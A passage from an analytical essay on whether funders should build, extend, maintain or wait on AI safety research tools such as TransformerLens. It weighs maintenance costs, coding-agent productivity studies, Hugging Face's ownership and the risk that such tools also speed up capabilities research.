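The assumption is most likely to fail if maintainers choose popular models to support. If a new model family is attracting attention and users keep requesting it, papers about it would have increased anyway. If there would have been 16 papers without support, the true effect would be 2 instead of 5.

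Data from earlier years can reveal some of this. If the supported family had already risen from 6 papers to 10 in the year before support, while the other rose from 9 to 10, its existing lead in growth of 3 papers a year could account for 3 of the estimated 5. Flat trends beforehand would be reassuring, but they couldn't rule out the possibility that a model became popular in the same month as it gained support.

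A better test would use models that gained tool support for reasons unrelated to their popularity, as the cell collections moved because of institutes' budgets. TransformerLens 3.0 may provide such cases because it added many architectures at once, so some models probably gained support without a surge of interest just beforehand. However, the maintainers still chose which architectures to include. Researchers could also already use NNsight on many of the same models, so the study would measure what TransformerLens adds to NNsight, which is likely to be less than what it adds to plain hooks.

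Researchers might also switch models because of the support. Suppose that each family would have reached 15 papers without it, and that the support caused two projects to move from the second family to the first and one new project to begin in the first. The counts would be 18 and 13, as in the table. The estimate would still be 5, although the field gained only one paper. Furman and Stern checked for switching by looking at related articles, and an AI study could check whether the total across all families rose.

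Chance also affects the estimate. If papers appear independently and at random, the variance of each yearly count is about equal to the count. The variance of the estimated effect is then 10 + 18 + 10 + 13 = 51, which gives a standard error of about 7. An estimate of 5 from one pair of families is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 9 papers to a gain of 19. Detecting an average effect of 5 with reasonable confidence would take about 16 such pairs, or more if the counts vary more than this model assumes. There may not be that many families with ten papers a year on their internals, so a first study might do better to compare individual models or count experiments in public code, even though variants of the same model are not fully independent.

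## Choosing whether to build, extend or wait

Funders and engineers can't measure a proposed tool's effect before it exists, so they have to predict it and compare the proposal with other ways of meeting the same need. They usually have five choices.

| Choice | Conditions that favour it | Usual failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use general tools as they are | The work is ordinary loading, training, running or scoring | Teams write the same private scripts, each with its own bugs | Several groups ask about the same workaround |
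| Contribute a feature to a general tool | The tool's other users want the feature too | The maintainers ignore it, or drop it later | Recent outside contributions have waited for months |
| Build a thin layer on top | The general tool does the hard part but is awkward for research | An update to the general tool breaks the layer | The layer works only with an old release |
| Build a separate tool | No general tool can do the work, or its owner has a stake in the results | The tool falls behind the field | Requests for new models arrive faster than developers can meet them |
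| Pay to maintain an existing tool | Many projects depend on it and would find it hard to replace | The only maintainer leaves, or the money sustains a tool that users should abandon | One person makes every release, or developers switch off failing tests |

### When a general tool is nearly enough

A funder can first give an engineer two days and a coding agent to try the proposed work using only general tools. At $75 an hour, this costs about $1,200. If the engineer succeeds, the new tool would mostly add convenience, and the funder can ask how many people want it. If the engineer fails, the funder learns what the tool has to do.

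A team that uses a general tool can also rely on others to keep it current. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 29 October release of Hugging Face's model library that added Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. The developers of a separate tool would have to add each such model themselves.

An engineer who contributes a missing feature passes most of its upkeep to the general tool's maintainers, so they have a reason to refuse it. Their response depends a lot on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) studied pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by coding agents, and found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long the requests took to resolve. So before writing any code, it is worth checking how a project treated its last 20 outside contributions.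 Some projects, such as Inspect Evals, restrict outside contributions.

A feature is more likely to survive if the tool's main users need it. vLLM's developers need saved activations for speculative decoding, but they would have less reason to maintain a feature for inserting activations, so whoever contributed it might have to keep repairing it. Maintainers of safety tools drop features too. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer announced that he had removed a recently added feature for sparse autoencoders at the last minute, and he directed its users to SAELens.

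### Thin layers and separate tools

TransformerLens started as a separate tool and became a layer only in version 3.0, and the change took a long time. On Manifund, Meyer expected a beta in two months. He later reported that the beta covered 90% of uses. Larson says the team worked towards the finished version for more than a year.

Part of the difficulty was that researchers had written a lot of code for the old version. The new one still accepts the old names for models and hooks, but Larson warns that these aliases have "a real maintenance cost", and he may remove them in version 4. A funder who pays for a separate tool may therefore pay again when its developers replace it, and users have to spend time switching.

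Anyone proposing a separate tool should explain why a layer on top of a general one wouldn't do. One good reason is that no general tool works with the models in question, as when Anthropic built Garcon in 2021. Another is independence, which matters most for the parts of a test that define misbehaviour. Inconsistent names in a general tool aren't a good enough reason, because a small layer like nnterp can fix them.

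The main risk of building a layer on a general tool is that somebody else controls the tool's code. The budget should therefore include running automatic tests, like those in nnterp, against every new release.

### Paying for maintenance

Maintenance can be very cheap for the number of people it helps. Meyer estimated that $30,000 would let him manage TransformerLens for the rest of 2025. A commenter on Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library. That is $60 per repository, so if an hour of work is worth $75, the grant would pay for itself by saving each one 48 minutes. Many of those repositories are probably inactive, but if only 50 are in use, the grant would need to save each of them eight hours.

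McDougall, one of the developers of Gemma Scope 2, supported the request, writing that maintaining such libraries is neglected and difficult. He said TransformerLens had been invaluable for creating ARENA, a training course. Nanda said he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve. Their comments are better evidence of need than a download count because they could describe what they used the library for, though Nanda was not neutral.

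Personal contacts have kept TransformerLens going. Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, asked Meyer to become the main maintainer, and Meyer at first did the job part-time. Meyer had worked with Larson on earlier projects and introduced him to the library before Larson took over. Both handovers worked, but a future maintainer may not know a suitable successor. A funder could pay for a second maintainer to overlap with the first. The $3,000 for Meyer's mentee partly did this.

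Tests can reveal trouble before users notice it. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide, the developers have quarantined the main acceptance tests for the old way of loading models because the tests were interfering with each other, so changes to that code go in "essentially untested" at the acceptance level. This may be sensible, since they plan to remove the old code in the next major version, but anyone whose research still depends on it should move off it or pay someone to repair the tests.

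Sometimes it is right to stop maintaining a tool, as METR did with Vivaria. A grant for upkeep should state in advance what would end the maintenance, such as a substitute that handles most users' work.

### What calls for proposals reveal

Funders' requests can show which tools nobody is offering to build. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) writes that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. The examples include tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use, software to help companies notice and block attempts to steal a model's weights, and software for training and running advanced models under confidential computing, which protects data even during processing.

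A lack of applications suggests that another non-profit is unlikely to build these tools soon. It is weaker evidence about companies, which don't apply to foundations. An AI company has strong reasons to stop thieves from copying its weights, and Hobbhahn expects a large market for monitoring agents. A funder should therefore ask companies that might build the tools about their plans before assuming a gap will last.

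A call for proposals is also weak evidence that users exist. The Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* call invites people to "formalize, test, or build coordination infrastructure" for a world with many AI systems. An applicant could satisfy the call with a working tool that nobody adopts, so they still have to find users.

A shortage of grantmakers may be a bigger constraint than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. If so, small maintenance grants are at a disadvantage, because checking a request for $13,000 may take nearly as long as checking one for $400,000. One solution is to give a trusted person a budget for many small grants.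 Nanda's quick decision to pay for Meyer's two months shows that this can work well.

Funders can change direction quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, the organisation stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the request and expected to support fewer projects than planned. A team whose tool needs years of upkeep should look for a second source of money before the first runs out.

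### What coding agents have changed so far

If coding agents make software cheaper to build, the funder's tool costs less, but it also becomes easier for someone else to build a substitute. Evidence on the size of these effects is mixed.

METR (2026) ran two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed their tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both later estimates are compatible with no speedup. METR thinks they understate the speedup, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

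*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, review it and publish it.

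Demirer and colleagues describe this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code makes up poorly for a lack of human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, output is

Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H is human effort. Equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. Doubling the code while keeping human effort the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so the next improvement has to come from people reviewing more, or from software that needs less review.

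Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Something similar may happen with research tools. Agents make it more likely that a substitute will exist in three months, but not necessarily that researchers will find it, trust it and use it.

### The worked example with cheaper code

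In the earlier invented example, a $400,000 tool saves 60 researchers 80 hours each a year for three years. Suppose coding agents raise the chance of an equally good substitute to 0.9 and shorten the wait for it to three months. The tool's expected saving then falls to 2,520 hours, at about $159 per hour. If agents also cut the cost of building the tool to $100,000, each hour saved costs about $40, well below the $75 cost of an hour of a researcher's time.

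Assuming that the cost falls to $100,000 is very optimistic, because $300,000 of the original budget paid for the builders' time and the other $100,000 paid for other things. Agents would have to do all the builders' work for free, or reduce the other costs too. If agents reduced the builders' time by only 18%, as in METR's more favourable estimate, the tool would cost $346,000, or $137 per hour saved. If they made builders 2.8 times as productive, matching the rise in saved changes, it would cost about $207,000, or $82 per hour saved. Both figures are above $75 per hour, so the tool would not be worth building in either case. These estimates come from tools that developers used between 2022 and early 2026, and newer agents may do better.

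Agents can also reduce the benefit, because users can ask them to write the code the tool would have provided. With a $100,000 budget and the same substitute, the tool has to save each user at least 42 hours a year to justify its cost at $75 an hour. A library that used to save 80 hours could easily fall below 42 if an agent now does most of the setup.

### Costs that coding agents don't remove

Agents do little to reduce the computing cost of running a model on billions of tokens. A proposal for a new Gemma Scope, or for open models with saved checkpoints, is mostly a request for computing time, so cheaper code hardly affects it and doesn't make a substitute much more likely.

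More code means more to check for correctness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company with a mandate to double output using AI. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Automated review may help, but developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) still struggled with the volume when they used it.

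Open-source AI projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a human review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

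Agents' code also seems to hold up well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed accepted changes from five agents for 90 days and found that none needed more upkeep per line than human code. Developers later reversed 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% from Devin and 11.5% from people. The code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents may have received easier tasks.

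Reversals are a poor guide to errors in a research tool, however, because nobody reverses a mistake that gives a believable answer. An interpretability library needs tests with correct results that developers can work out beforehand. For example, replacing an activation with itself must leave the model's answer unchanged. In a standard transformer, copying the entire residual stream from the clean run at one layer, at every position, must give a recovery of 1, apart from rounding. An agent can write such tests in minutes, but someone who understands the experiment has to choose them.

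Agents can make it easy for every team to write its own evaluation framework and converters between the formats. The teams still have to agree on shared standards themselves, such as what counts as a refusal and how many attempts a model gets, or the converted results won't be comparable.

Suppose the $100,000 tool also costs $50,000 a year to maintain. If the funder stops paying as soon as a substitute arrives, the expected upkeep is $26,250 and each hour saved costs about $50. If the funder keeps paying for all three years, upkeep is $150,000 and each hour costs $99. Whether the tool was a good investment therefore depends on someone noticing the substitute and being willing to shut the tool down.

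### When the general infrastructure changes owner

All of these calculations depend on the general tools staying available. Hugging Face is a good case to check, because TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp all rely on its model code, and researchers get most of their open weights from its hub.

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the company's annualised revenue (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Delangue had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, so an owner's past statements are not much of a guarantee.

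Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. In late October, NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had publicly championed open models, resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported doubts about whether a new leader would share his strategy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, days after its chair had said the board did not intend to.

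Nvidia has promised to support models from every developer and not to require its own chips. It also has a commercial reason to keep open models popular. OpenAI, Amazon and other large customers are designing their own chips, so Nvidia sees open models as an important future source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). The more plausible risk for researchers is that Hugging Face's software will gradually work best on Nvidia hardware, which would matter mainly to laboratories that use Google's or AMD's chips.

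Access can also shrink when other companies react to a sale. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought the company behind it. Nvidia's rivals could similarly put less work into Hugging Face.

Researchers can protect themselves cheaply against some of this. Hugging Face's library is open source, so others could maintain their own version, though they would have to find the engineers. Ten models the size of Qwen3-235B take up about 4.7 terabytes, so copies would fit on one large hard drive. Replacing the hub as the place where developers publish new models would be much harder.

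A funder might maintain a second tool as insurance. In the example with $50,000 a year of upkeep, suppose there is a 20% chance that the substitute's owner withdraws it after a year. Maintaining the funder's tool for all three years adds 1,512 expected hours and costs an extra $123,750, or about $82 per hour. If an hour is worth $75, this is slightly too expensive, but it becomes worthwhile once the chance of withdrawal exceeds about 22%. A cheaper option is to archive the tool with its tests and revive it if necessary.

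### Tools that help capabilities research

A tool that helps people study models may also help them make models more powerful. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress increases the danger should count this as a drawback.

The clearest documented example so far is Transluce's use of Docent to find the missing software packages that had lowered GPT-4o's score on hacking tasks. Adding the packages corrected the test without improving the model, but a company could use the same method to find out why its agent fails and then train it to do better. Agent evaluations raise a similar concern, because their tasks, sandbox and automatic scorer are also most of what a company needs for reinforcement learning.

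The evidence for interpretability libraries is weaker. The Manifund commenter listed Meta Research among the organisations whose code depends on TransformerLens, along with safety groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. This shows that a company developing advanced models has used the library, but not that the library improved its models.

If somebody else would have built the tool anyway, as people often reply, then building it does less harm but also less good. If the tool is unique for T years on average, its net effect is T × (S − C), where S is the yearly benefit to safety and C is the yearly harm from faster capabilities research. When C is larger than S, the tool does net harm for any positive T.

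A better reply is that AI companies have more substitutes than independent researchers do. For example, Anthropic had Garcon before outsiders had TransformerLens. Suppose companies have a 0.9 chance of getting an equivalent within three months, while independent researchers have a 0.3 chance of getting one within 18 months. Over three years, the tool would then make a difference to the companies for an average of 0.525 years and to the independent researchers for an average of 2.55 years. It would do more good than harm unless each year of the companies' use did more than about five times as much harm as each year of the independent researchers' use did good. The harm could be that large, since far more people and money go into making models more capable than into safety.

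The objection therefore seems weak for a library that edits activations on a small model, but more serious for tools that improve an agent's performance or supply ready-made training tasks. A funder can reduce the risk by publishing an evaluation framework but keeping the tasks private, though this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Some safety tools, such as software that stops people from stealing a model's weights, hardly raise the problem because they give little help to anyone trying to train a better model.

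### A checklist for a proposal

1. Name ten likely users and ask what each would do without the tool.
2. Have an engineer try the work for two days with general tools and a coding agent.
3. Ask the maintainers of the nearest existing tool whether they would accept the feature, and what it would cost them to maintain.
4. Estimate the chance of a substitute and the wait for it, then repeat the calculation with a 0.9 chance and a three-month wait.
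5. Split the budget into builders' time, computing power, checking and upkeep, and reduce only the costs that agents can actually lower.
6. Ask for tests with known answers, to run again after every update to the general tools.
7. Name the person who will maintain the tool after the grant ends, and the conditions for closing it.
8. Find out who owns each service the tool needs, and what users would do if they lost access.
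9. Ask whether AI companies would gain more from the tool than safety researchers would.

A funder who has decided to wait should reconsider if several users fail the two-day trial for the same reason, if the maintainers of general tools refuse to add the feature, or if nobody has built a substitute within a year. A funder who has decided to build should reconsider if another team releases a prototype that does half of what the planned tool would do, or if the ten named users haven't switched within three months of the first release. The best reason to stop funding an existing tool is that its users have started to leave.
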